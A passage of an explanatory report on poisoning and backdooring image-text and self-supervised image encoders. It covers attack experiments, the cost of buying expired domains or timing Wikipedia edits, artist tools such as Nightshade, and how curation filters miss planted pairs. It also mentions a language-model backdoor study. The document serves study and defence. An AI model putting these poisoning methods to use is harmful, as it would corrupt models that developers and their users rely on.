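A pair that the network already matches well has a $p$ close to one and hardly changes the network. Suppose the planted pair is in a batch with a bicycle and another dog, captioned "brown dog in the snow". The planted picture has a similarity of 0.5 to the other dog's caption, 0.2 to the bicycle's and 0.1 to its own teapot caption. With $\tau$ at 0.1 as before, the teapot caption gets only 1.7% of the total, so the loss is 4.07 and the pull is about 9.8. With its proper caption, the same picture would have a loss of 0.07 and a pull of 0.6. The false pair therefore pulls about 15 times as hard as an ordinary pair the network has already learned, and it keeps doing so until the network fits it.

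The network can reduce this loss by moving the picture towards the teapot caption or by moving the caption towards dogs. Only the first helps the attacker. Carlini and Terzis explain that using several different teapot captions makes the first outcome more likely, because moving one picture is simpler than moving all the captions. A supervised classifier can't reduce its loss in the second way, so in this respect image-text models are harder to poison.

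To make a backdoor, the attacker adds the same patch to many different pictures and gives them captions that all name the target, so the patch is the only thing the pictures have in common. Carlini and Terzis found that the embeddings of two unrelated pictures normally had a similarity of about 0.1. When 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, two pictures with the patch had a similarity of 0.78, which suggests the encoder largely ignored what else was in them.

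### Three pictures in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP-style models on two datasets of captioned web pictures: Conceptual Captions, with 3 million examples, and a 15-million-example part of the YFCC collection. For targeted poisoning, they picked a picture and one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random. With three planted examples among the 3 million, 40% of the models, or about 13 of 32, put the picture in that category when used for zero-shot classification. In the larger dataset, 15 planted examples, the same poisoning rate of 0.0001%, succeeded 20% of the time. An earlier attack on models trained with a mixture of labelled and unlabelled pictures needed about 1,000 times that rate.

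Targeted poisoning of this kind has a narrow use, because the attacker plants copies of the exact picture they want the model to misclassify and so must know that picture in advance. It suits someone who wants a search engine to misclassify a particular photograph, but not someone who wants to make a street camera's software misclassify what it records.

Backdoors needed more planted examples. With 300 among the 3 million, a rate of 0.01%, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. The patch measured 16 by 16 pixels, about half a percent of the area of a 224 by 224 image. A 4 by 4 patch had a measurable effect on the embeddings with only 75 planted examples, so an inspector would have to look for patches that small. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

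The outcome also depends on how the developer uses the encoder. In the targeted attack, linear probes and zero-shot classifiers failed together. With a backdoor, a zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable while a linear probe on the same encoder was not. Carlini and Terzis could not explain this difference, but it may arise because a zero-shot classifier compares images with sentences much like the planted captions. A pet insurer that fits a probe might therefore escape some simple backdoors by luck.

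### The test on 400 million pairs

These datasets were small by current standards, and the attacker wrote the captions, both of which made the attack easier. Carlini and colleagues instead used LAION-400M, an index dataset of about 408 million image-caption pairs, so their attacker could replace pictures but not captions.

An attacker can poison the data even though the captions are fixed. For a target such as "apple", the researchers found 1,000 captions that already contained the word and belonged to pictures on lapsed web domains that an attacker could have bought. In their own copy of the data, they replaced all 1,000 pictures with one unrelated picture, so that captions mentioning apples were now paired with it.

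They did this for ten pictures and ten categories. For another ten harmless pictures, they used captions that the index marked as unsafe. They aimed to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, treat them as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. They planted all 20 sets at once and trained one CLIP-style model for 32 passes over the data.

Six of the ten pictures ended up in the wrong object category, and the filter attack worked for nine of the ten. Each set of planted images made up 0.00025% of the dataset. The test shows that such an attack can work at this scale, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often. With ten trials, a result of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The trials also all used the same model, so they are not fully independent. The filter attack may have worked more often partly because of the thresholds involved. To be classified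 as an apple, a picture has to match that category better than 999 others, while the filter only needs it to be close enough to one of its unsafe concepts.

### Attacks on captioned pictures in 2025 and 2026

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) focused on the captions in *ToxicTextCLIP*. Captions from real pictures of the false category often mention a background that does not suit that category, which weakens the attack. Their software selects and rewrites captions so that the background fits too. They trained models on 1 million image-caption pairs and planted 35 captions for each of 24 pictures. The attack worked for 23 of the 24 pictures with data from Conceptual Captions and for 22 with data from YFCC, compared with 15 and 16 for an earlier method. The planted captions also read more naturally than the original web captions, by a standard measure of how predictable a text is.

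They also planted triggers in the text. When a model was trained with 100 planted pairs containing a rare made-up word, adding that word to a search query made a picture of a boat the first result 93% of the time on Conceptual Captions and 71% on YFCC. This backdoor affects people who search for pictures by typing, but it doesn't make a model misread a photograph with a patch on it.

Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) report the highest figures in *BadCLIP++*. They planted 1,500 pairs among 500,000 (0.3%), using a trigger that resembled a QR code. In zero-shot tests on ImageNet, the model then classified 99.99% of pictures with the trigger as "banana". The attack succeeded 65% of the time in tests with physical triggers.

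These numbers are weak evidence of how well planting pictures on the web would work. The experiment started from OpenAI's finished CLIP model and continued its training on the 500,000 pairs. The attacker also controlled that training and added special terms to the loss. Under the same conditions, even BadNets, a plain patch attack from 2017, reached 97%.

Two comparisons in *BadCLIP++* are more useful for judging exposure. With a linear probe on ImageNet, attack success fell to 87% for the new attack but to 0.2% for the plain patch. This contrast is much sharper than the one Carlini and Terzis found between probes and zero-shot classifiers. Liang and colleagues also removed their special loss terms and reused the planted data on four other models, which is closer to what an outsider could do. Attack success with a linear probe ranged from 77% to 99%. These models had still already been trained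 before they were trained further on a high concentration of poisoned data, as can happen when a company adapts a downloaded model to its own scraped pictures.

The image-text version of Chen and colleagues' attack was tested under conditions that also favoured the attacker, with 250 planted pairs among only 50,000. It succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

### The results side by side

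The table lists the number of planted examples per target, so experiments with several target pictures at once involved more in total. "One picture" means targeted poisoning. Some success rates are percentages of models or target pictures, and others are percentages of test inputs.

| Experiment | Training data | Goal | Planted | Poisoning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 130,000 pictures, no captions | Backdoor | About 650 | 0.5% | 9% to 29% |
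| Saha and colleagues | 1.3 million pictures, no captions | Backdoor | About 1,300 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 117,000 pictures, no captions | Backdoor, target not chosen | About 700 | 0.6% | 50% to 74% |
| Chen and colleagues | 130,000 pictures, no captions | Backdoor | About 650 | 0.5% | 65% to 97% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million pairs | One picture | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 15 million pairs | One picture | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
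| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million pairs | Backdoor | 300 | 0.01% | About 50% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 408 million pairs | One picture, wrong object | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 408 million pairs | One picture, marked unsafe | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 90% |
| Yao and colleagues | 1 million pairs | One picture | 35 | 0.0035% | 92% to 96% |
| Yao and colleagues | 1 million pairs | Backdoor in search text | 100 | 0.01% | 71% to 93% |
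| Chen and colleagues | 50,000 pairs | Backdoor | 250 | 0.5% | 93% to 100% |
| Liang and colleagues | 500,000 pairs, finished model, attacker controls training | Backdoor | 1,500 | 0.3% | 99.99% zero-shot, 87% with a probe |

The targeted attacks on captioned pictures used poisoning rates of 0.0035% or less, while the backdoor attacks on pictures without captions used 0.1% or more. Part of the difference comes from the goals, since changing how a model classifies one known picture is easier than making a patch work on any picture. But a backdoor attack through captions also worked at 0.01%, while Saha and colleagues' attack failed at 0.05%.

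### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

If an attack needs to poison a certain fraction of the dataset, a developer can make it harder by collecting more clean images. A dataset 1,000 times as large would force the attacker to plant 1,000 times as many images. Collecting more images doesn't provide this protection if the attack needs only a fixed number of planted ones, and it may even help the attacker, because a larger crawl has more places to plant them.

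Carlini and Terzis tested this for backdoors in captioned pictures. They kept the number of planted examples at 300 and increased the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pictures, so the planted share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. The effect of the patch on the embeddings stayed almost constant. With 75 planted examples, the effect also held steady in datasets of up to a million pictures, but weakened at 2 and 3 million. These results suggest that extra clean data makes little difference once there are enough planted examples, though the number needed may rise as the dataset grows. The test covered a sixtyfold range of dataset sizes and measured how similar the embeddings of patched pictures became, not how often a classifier chose the target.

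The targeted attacks suggest that a larger dataset dilutes the poison somewhat. Planting 15 examples among 15 million worked half as often as planting 3 among 3 million, whereas it should have worked at least as well if only the count mattered. Size may not be the only reason, because YFCC's captions are noisier and models trained on it are less accurate, as Yao and colleagues also found.

For pictures without captions, the closest comparison could support either view. It comes from two of Saha and colleagues' experiments, which used the same method, target category and square. In ImageNet-100, about 650 planted Rottweilers produced 458 false positives, or 9.3% of the possible total. In the full 1,000-category ImageNet, which is ten times as large, about 1,300 planted Rottweilers produced 1,013 false positives, or 2.0%. Twice as many planted pictures therefore produced a much lower rate of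 false positives. But clean encoders also make this mistake less often when there are 1,000 categories to choose from. Relative to a clean encoder, the number of false positives rose about 18-fold in the first experiment and 19-fold in the second. The larger dataset also has many other dog breeds, and the model classified some patched pictures as those breeds, such as the Doberman, instead.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean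 text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the additional clean data.

Something similar may happen with images. Carlini and Terzis always failed to backdoor an encoder with 1 million parameters, sometimes succeeded with 5 million, and consistently succeeded with 30 million. But there are good reasons not to apply the figure of 250 to image models.

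A trigger phrase reaches a language model unchanged, but random cropping can remove a trigger patch from an image, and blurring can erase a faint one. The planted documents also teach the language model the exact output the attacker wants. An image encoder outputs only an embedding, so the attack must still work after someone builds a classifier on it. The linear probe results show how much of the attack's effect can be lost at that step.

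Even for text, a backdoor that triggers more complicated behaviour than gibberish may need more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. A fixed count is therefore a reasonable working assumption for simple backdoors, but it may not always hold.

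### From the experiments to billions of pictures

The largest dataset in the table, LAION-400M, is about the size of the one used to train the original CLIP. The English part of LAION-5B has 2.3 billion pairs, almost six times as many as LAION-400M. The experiments on pictures without captions are much further from current practice. Their largest training set had 1.3 million pictures, while DINOv3 learned from 1.689 billion, about 1,300 times as many. Most of these experiments also used small encoders and methods from around 2020. DINOv3 still matches crops of the same picture, so Saha and colleagues' explanation could apply to it, but its training adds other tasks and its largest version is far bigger than those encoders.

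This gap matters more for some attacks than for others. To make a model trained on 2.3 billion pairs misclassify one picture, an attacker would need about 1,000 planted examples if the number from the LAION-400M test carries over, and just under 6,000 if the share of the data does. Both numbers are small, so a developer who trains on captions should take targeted poisoning seriously even before it is known which assumption holds. For a backdoor planted through captions, the same two assumptions give 300 and about 230,000 examples.

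The two estimates differ even more for an encoder trained only on pictures. At the scale of DINOv3, Saha and colleagues' attack would take 650 pictures if the number needed stays fixed, or 8.4 million if the share of the training set stays fixed. One person could post 650 pictures in an afternoon, but posting 8.4 million would take an organised campaign.

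## Can an outsider get chosen images into a training set, and has it happened?

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the planted pictures straight into the training set, but a real attacker has to get them in from outside. The attacker can post pictures and hope a developer collects them, take over web addresses that a published dataset already lists, or edit a public page just before someone copies it. Carlini and colleagues studied takeovers and timed edits in 2022 and 2023, and concluded that an attacker with little money or skill could carry out either. But as of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider poisoning an image dataset to make a model misbehave.

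### Posting pictures and waiting

Anyone can post pictures online for free and write their captions, but they usually can't tell which websites a developer will scrape, or when. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) think it highly likely that developers will miss a large share of the pictures planted this way.

Guessing is easier when a company trains on pictures from its own platform. Someone who wants to influence a Meta encoder, for example, knows to post on Instagram. For DINOv3, Meta kept about one in ten of the 17 billion Instagram pictures it started with. If planted pictures were all among the 17 billion and were kept at the same rate, getting 650 into the training set would take about 6,500 posts, which one person could manage. But the selection was not random, so the rate for planted pictures could be much higher or lower.

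### Buying addresses that a dataset already lists

Website owners rent their domain names. If an owner stops paying, a stranger can rent the name and put different pictures at the addresses an index dataset already lists.

Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who built the index saw one picture and later downloaders get another. The index is public, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which websites a developer will use. They also don't need to know when the next download will happen, since the replacement stays up as long as they pay for the domain. But they can't affect anyone who downloaded the pictures before the takeover.

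To measure how many pictures an attacker could replace, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two locations. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which of these domains were for sale and calculated how many pictures an attacker could control for $1,000 by first buying the domains with the most pictures per dollar. The table shows five of the datasets. The fourth column gives minimum percentages, and the last column gives the corresponding numbers of pictures.

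| Dataset | Pictures | On expired domains | Buyable for 1,000 dollars | Buyable pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | About 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | About 14,000 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | About 204,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | About 747,000 |
| English part of LAION-5B (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | About 232,000 |

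Some attacks would have been possible on a much smaller budget. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures, or roughly 680 per dollar. The training test on that dataset used only 1,000 replaced pictures per target.

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48% of the pictures were on expired domains. But a new dataset can be vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for 1,000 dollars. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, long enough for some of the domains collected first to expire.

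### The captions have to fit

These totals overstate what an attacker could do to an image-text model, because the captions in the index have to suit the target. For their LAION-400M test, Carlini and colleagues picked ten object categories that each had at least 1,000 suitable captions on cheap expired domains. The domains needed for all ten categories cost no more than 1,000 dollars in total.

Many other targets would probably not have met this condition. Shan and colleagues counted words in the captions of 600 million pictures from LAION-5B and found that over 92% of nouns appeared in less than 0.04% of captions. If such a noun were spread evenly across domains, it would appear in the captions of at most about 80 of the 204,000 buyable pictures in LAION-400M. Even "night", which appeared in 0.22% of captions, would be in only about 450.

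Words are spread unevenly across domains. A fruit seller's former website may have thousands of captions that mention apples, and an attacker can search the index for such domains. The researchers also didn't test whether fewer than 1,000 pictures would be enough. An attacker who would accept any of several targets therefore has a good chance of finding suitable captions, but one who needs a particular rare target may not.

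Captions don't matter if the developer trains on the pictures alone. The 204,000 pictures are over 300 times as many as Saha and colleagues planted in ImageNet-100, but they make up 0.05% of LAION-400M, a share at which their attack had almost no effect. Whether $1,000 would pay for such a backdoor depends on whether the number or the share of planted pictures matters more.

### Who would have downloaded the replacements?

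A takeover only works if people still download the dataset. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests from August 2022 onwards. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, some from ordinary visitors and web crawlers.

To identify dataset downloads, they looked for IP addresses that requested at least 90% of a dataset's pictures on their domains, including at least one from each of the six domains. At least half of the address's requests also had to be for that dataset. By this strict standard, they counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, in a period they give as six months in one place and twelve in another. Conceptual Captions had at least 29 downloads a month and LAION-400M at least 10.

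This is a count of opportunities for poisoning, and some of the downloaders may never have trained a model. But it leaves out people who downloaded only part of a dataset, as most users of the largest datasets do. The researchers did not poison any data, because their server answered every image request with an error message. Comparing each image with a secure fingerprint of the original would have blocked a real attack, but none of the large captioned datasets supplied such fingerprints when the study began.

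### Editing a page before the snapshot

Some attackers can change a page only briefly. Wikipedia's editors undo much of the vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever an article contained when the software copied it. Carlini and colleagues call it frontrunning poisoning when someone makes a malicious edit just before the article is copied.

Wikipedia copied its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and published each job's start time. The software went through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace and took nearly a day. By studying the previous snapshot, the researchers could usually predict when the software would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. Allowing for measurement uncertainty, they assumed that an attacker could make an edit within about an hour before an article was copied. About 32% of the edits that editors later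 undid had stayed up for longer than that.

From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshots of 6.5% of English articles. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found a median of 8.2%. Of these languages, 22 (63%) were easier to poison than English, because smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable.

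The researchers calculated all this from past edits and changed no articles. In practice, Wikipedia would probably block anyone who vandalised 6.5% of it. An attacker who targets only a few articles is more likely to succeed, because they can repeat an edit after someone undoes it.

The estimate is less informative about image models because it covers articles as a whole, not their pictures specifically. An edit can swap a picture or rewrite its caption, and some index datasets list many pictures from Wikipedia, but Carlini and colleagues did not measure how many altered pictures or captions would enter a dataset. Buying expired domains is a more dependable way to poison a particular index dataset. Neither method helps much against a private collection such as Meta's Instagram pictures, where the attacker has to post pictures and hope they are used for training.

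### A search for past takeovers

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They looked for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now returned different pictures.

The researchers had the original pictures from Conceptual Captions, so they could compare them directly with what the domains now returned. Among all domains with more than ten pictures, they found one that a speculator had bought and that returned an advertisement in place of every picture. Split-view poisoning relies on this kind of substitution, but there was no sign that the buyer meant to influence a model.

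Researchers compared LAION-400M's 2021 release data with two downloads from 2022. By August 2022, 183 million of the 408 million pictures, or 45%, had changed noticeably. The researchers sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found nothing malicious.

The search makes a large, crude takeover of either dataset by 2022 unlikely, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Carlini and Terzis sometimes succeeded with three planted examples in Conceptual Captions, few enough to fit on a domain left out of the search. In LAION-400M, 4.2 million domains had at least one changed picture, and the researchers who ran the search examined only a small fraction of them. They also had to compare CLIP embeddings because they lacked the original files, so they may have missed pictures with only a small patch added.

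### Artists who alter their own pictures

Some artists openly try to put misleading pictures into training data because developers use their work without permission. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago built a program called Nightshade for them. It makes slight changes to a picture of a dog, for example, so that an image generator processes it much like a picture of a cat. People still see a dog, and the caption still fits. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures will draw a cat when someone asks for a dog.

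In laboratory tests, 100 altered pictures for a word such as "dog" were enough to make the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draw something else 85% of the time. A simpler attack, which paired ordinary pictures of cats with captions about dogs, needed 500 to 1,000 pictures.

The training runs were small, however. Shan and colleagues trained one generator on 1 million image-caption pairs, and three others, including Stable Diffusion XL, were already pretrained and received only 100,000 new pairs. When the researchers gave the first generator more clean pictures related to a word, the number of altered pictures they needed rose in proportion, at about 2% of the clean ones. The three larger generators had originally been trained on an average of 986,000 related pictures per word. If the 2% figure holds at that scale, poisoning one word during such a model's original training would take almost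 20,000 altered pictures. Artists could produce that many, but they would have to agree on which words to attack.

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, an earlier program that makes an artist's style harder to copy, together had almost nine million downloads, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). But these figures don't show how many altered pictures developers have collected, or whether those pictures have made any released model's output worse.

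Developers may also be able to undo the changes. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public tools to produce altered pictures and trained a program to recognise and remove the alterations. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones. This is a serious problem for artists, who all use the same public program. Training a detector would be much harder against an attacker who keeps their method secret.

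Nightshade is a poor guide to the risk for encoders. Shan and colleagues found that its changes to images have little effect on CLIP-style models, probably because these learn a different task from image generators. An altered picture of a dog should still get an embedding close to those of other dogs.

A program called Kudurru, from the start-up Spawning, comes closer to split-view poisoning. It detects bulk downloads of pictures and lets website owners block them or send back something else. Michigan Public (2023) gives a picture of a raised middle finger as an example. More than a thousand websites had joined by the end of 2023, according to The Star's *Artists use tech weapons against AI copycats* (2023).

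Spawning's co-founder Mat Dryhurst later wrote that Kudurru had "shut down global AI image training" for two half-hour periods, as HOLO's *Mat Dryhurst Resurfaces Prescient Data Defence Network* (2025) reports. This is probably an exaggeration, because companies that had already stored their pictures could have carried on training. Kudurru may well have interrupted many downloads, since in early tests it blocked img2dataset, the download program that seems to have made 77% of the requests to Carlini and colleagues' domains. None of these reports states how many substitute pictures ended up in a dataset.

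### Protest and propaganda

In 2026 a wider online movement called on people to poison AI training data. Its supporters mostly suggest flooding the web with misleading text, although TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* also mentions artists who use Nightshade. According to TechRadar, large commercial models are hard to poison because companies filter their data. It expects the danger to be greater for specialised systems, such as those in hospitals and banks, because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks.

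A dispute about Wikimedia Commons, the free media library that supplies many of Wikipedia's pictures, shows how hard it can be to tell poisoning from ordinary bias. In June 2026 the Polish Press Agency reported that a search there for "annexation of Crimea" gave 51 results, over 40 of them from the Russian president's website or a Russian television station in Sevastopol. Marcin Żabiński, who heads a Polish institute and advises the foreign ministry on disinformation, told the agency that Russia uses the library for propaganda, and that so much Russian material appears there because AI models learn from the library. Forsal.pl's *Czy sztuczna inteligencja powiela dezinformację?* also quotes his warning that uploaders can influence models through the descriptions they give files.

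The association Wikimedia Polska replied that it saw no grounds for claiming documented, coordinated Russian interference. The library accepts only files with a free licence. The Russian president's website publishes some of its material under such a licence, while many other photographs of the events are not free to reuse.

The licence convincingly explains much of the imbalance, and the report contains no evidence that anyone uploaded the files to change a model. Even if the files are genuine and their descriptions accurate, a model trained on them could learn a one-sided view of the annexation, much as a model trained on ImageNet learns a mostly Western view of the world. Removing false captions would not fix this, because the problem is which pictures are missing.

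### Are attacks rare, or does nobody notice them?

Attacks on image datasets are probably rare. Carlini and colleagues point out that criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware, steal data or show advertisements. These uses can bring a quick profit, while a planted picture may have no effect until a developer trains a model months later. The attacker may never find out whether it worked, and would also need a way to show the trigger to a product that uses the model in order to profit from a backdoor.

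There is some evidence of poisoning in industry, though not specifically through web images. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. They found that attacks on these systems, including poisoning, do occur, but concluded that such attacks are less common than other security incidents.

Official warnings add little evidence about how often this happens. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK tell organisations not to assume that web-scale datasets are free of malicious content. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls attacks on such datasets "increasingly practical", but its example is the same work on expired domains, not a new incident.

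A successful attack would probably also go unnoticed. A poisoned model can score as well as a clean one in ordinary tests, and someone who doesn't know the trigger has little reason to try it. Outsiders can't inspect private training sets. Even with a public index, a suspicious picture may be hard to trace. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that LAION-5B, for example, does not record the web page where its makers found each picture's address.

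The abuse images stayed in LAION-5B, a public dataset, for more than a year before anyone reported them. According to the AI Incident Database, the investigators found them by comparing the dataset with fingerprints of known abuse images and looking for pictures with similar embeddings. There is no list of fingerprints for pictures that an attacker has just made.

Attempts to influence chatbots are easier to notice than attempts to poison image models. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that researchers accuse of trying to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Other researchers found popular chatbots citing websites linked to the network. The chatbots may have found these pages through a web search rather than in training, but either way a user can read the claim and check the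 source. Nobody can check an embedding this way, and anyone who sees a misclassified picture will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that people rarely try to poison image datasets. It is stronger evidence only against large takeovers of Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M before late 2022. To estimate their risk, developers have to consider how much an attack on their own data would cost and what someone could gain from it, rather than count known incidents.

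## Does automatic curation keep planted images out?

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. The makers of DINOv3 and LAION-5B each discarded about nine-tenths of what they collected. They select data to make models more accurate, and software that picks out useful pictures doesn't necessarily reject harmful ones. It will probably drop a picture of a dog captioned "a china teapot", but a photograph of a Rottweiler with a small coloured square in one corner still looks like a useful picture of a Rottweiler.

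Throwing away nine-tenths of a collection does not in itself lower the poisoning rate. If a filter keeps a fraction $s_p$ of the planted pictures and a fraction $s$ of all pictures, the rate changes from $r$ to

$$r' = r \cdot \frac{s_p}{s}$$

A filter that keeps 10% of planted images and 10% of all others removes most of the planted images but doesn't change their share of the dataset. That share falls only if the filter rejects planted images more often than ordinary ones, and it rises if the filter rejects them less often.

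### Removing duplicates

Most pipelines start by removing copies. Software computes a short fingerprint of each picture to find exact copies, then a trained network looks for near-copies, such as resized versions. In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (Vo, Khalidov and colleagues, 2024), the first step left 1.2 billion web pictures and the second left 743 million. The second step also removed near-copies of the test pictures.

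Removing near-copies could hinder targeted poisoning, which relies on many copies of one picture. A developer who removed them after downloading the dataset might have kept only one of the 1,000 in the LAION-400M test.

But Carlini and Terzis point out that such cleaning is meant to remove obvious noise and is "not intended to be a security mechanism". They found that tiny changes to a picture get past exact matching without weakening the attack. They expect that attackers could also evade near-copy detectors, because these rely on neural networks, which nobody has yet made reliable against deliberately altered inputs.

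Removing near-copies affects backdoors even less, because the planted pictures can be hundreds of different photographs that share only the patch. If none of them counted as a near-copy, cutting the dataset from 1.2 billion pictures to 743 million would raise the poisoning rate by a factor of 1.6.

### Checking that the caption fits

LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each pair matched and dropped pairs below a fixed score. Others keep a fixed share of the pairs. DataComp is a benchmark in which researchers filter the same pool of pairs and train the same model on what they keep. One of its baselines, which *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) uses for comparison, keeps the 30% with the highest CLIP scores.

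Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, measured how many planted pairs a similarity filter removes. They ran the filter on data from 19 attacks, at a setting that removed about 5% of clean pairs. The table shows seven of the attacks. The last column comes from applying the formula above to their figures, so 100% means the filter left the poisoning rate unchanged.

| Attack | Planted pairs removed | Clean pairs removed | Poisoning rate afterwards, relative to before |
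|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 4.6% | 3% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 4.1% | 7% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 4.9% | 77% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 4.8% | 95% |
| C² Attack | 1.1% | 5.1% | 104% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 5.2% | 105% |

The first three attacks pair pictures with captions that describe something else, and the filter is designed to detect such mismatches. If it worked equally well on the 300 planted pairs in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiment, about eight would be left. Their results probably overstate the danger to a developer who filters by similarity, because Carlini and Terzis put the planted pairs directly into the training set.

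The filter is almost useless against attacks whose pictures and texts match. It removed none of the Shadowcast pairs, which poison a model that answers questions about pictures, and their share of the data rose slightly because the filter removed other pairs. Across all 19 attacks, it removed an average of 36.5% of planted pairs, but for most individual attacks it removed either more than 90% or less than 20%.

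A stricter threshold would remove more planted pairs, but also more clean ones. DataComp's baseline discards 70% of all pairs. If a planted image matches its caption as well as a typical clean one does, it has the same 30% chance of being kept, and the poisoning rate doesn't change. An attacker can also use the public CLIP model to check in advance whether a pair will pass.

Removing over 90% of planted pairs may not be enough to stop an attack. Li and colleagues also built their own detector, which removed 91% of the ToxicTextCLIP pairs. The attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time against a model trained on the remaining data, compared with 93.1% without the detector. In a separate test, removing every planted pair cut the success rate to 1.55%. Li and colleagues argue that filters miss attacks because they assess each pair separately, while an attack works through the combined effect of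 many plausible pairs that push the model towards the same error.

Some captions are only partly wrong. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) first keeps the 70% of image-caption pairs with the highest similarity, which removes gross mismatches. To find smaller errors, it then replaces single phrases in each caption and measures how much the match worsens, which cuts the data to half its original size. A planted caption that names a similar breed of dog might pass the first step and fail the second, but the method is meant to improve training, not to catch attackers.

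The scores in an index dataset were computed from the original pictures, so a developer has to score the downloaded ones again to notice a replacement. Rescoring could catch many mismatches like those in the LAION-400M test. Developers already have to deal with more ordinary changes. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* reports that only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs in a DataComp pool were still available.

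### Balancing by the words in captions

Common words dominate web captions, so training on all of them gives a model too many examples of some things and too few of others. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct how OpenAI balanced CLIP's training data. Their method, MetaCLIP, starts with a list of 500,000 entries from Wikipedia (words, word pairs and article titles) and the dictionary database WordNet. It keeps only image-caption pairs whose caption contains at least one entry. About half the English pairs met this condition, which left 1.6 billion.

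The software then counts how often each entry occurs and aims for at most about 20,000 pairs per entry. It gives each pair one chance of selection for every entry in its caption. If entry $e$ occurs in $n_e$ captions, the probability of keeping a pair is

$$P(\text{kept}) = 1 - \prod_{e}\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{20{,}000}{n_e}\right)\right)$$

For example, a pair might have the caption "photo of a Rottweiler". The word "photo" occurred 54 million times, so it gives the pair only a 0.04% chance of being kept. If "Rottweiler" occurred 40,000 times, it would add a 50% chance. If it occurred 15,000 times, the pair would be certain to stay.

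Balancing makes models more accurate. Xu and colleagues trained models of the same design on 400 million pairs each and tested them on ImageNet without further training. Accuracy was 57.4% with a random selection of English pairs, 60.8% with pairs that matched an entry, and 65.5% after balancing.

The effect on planted pairs depends on how common the target is. Only 16,000 entries occurred more than 20,000 times, and 114,000 never occurred. The software keeps every pair that matches one of the other 370,000, planted or not. Since balancing shrank the pool from 1.6 billion pairs to 400 million, planted pairs that name one of these rarer targets would make up four times as large a share of the data. But if the target is a word that occurs 2 million times, the software keeps about 1% of the pairs that contain it, so about ten of 1,000 planted pairs would remain, unless their captions also contain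 a rarer entry.

MetaCLIP also selects image-caption pairs by their captions alone. A photo of a dog captioned "a china teapot" counts as a teapot, whether or not the photo contains a patch. A similarity filter would probably reject this pair. Developers can combine the two methods, but Xu and colleagues avoid similarity filters because nobody knows what biases they introduce.

### Selecting pictures that resemble a trusted set

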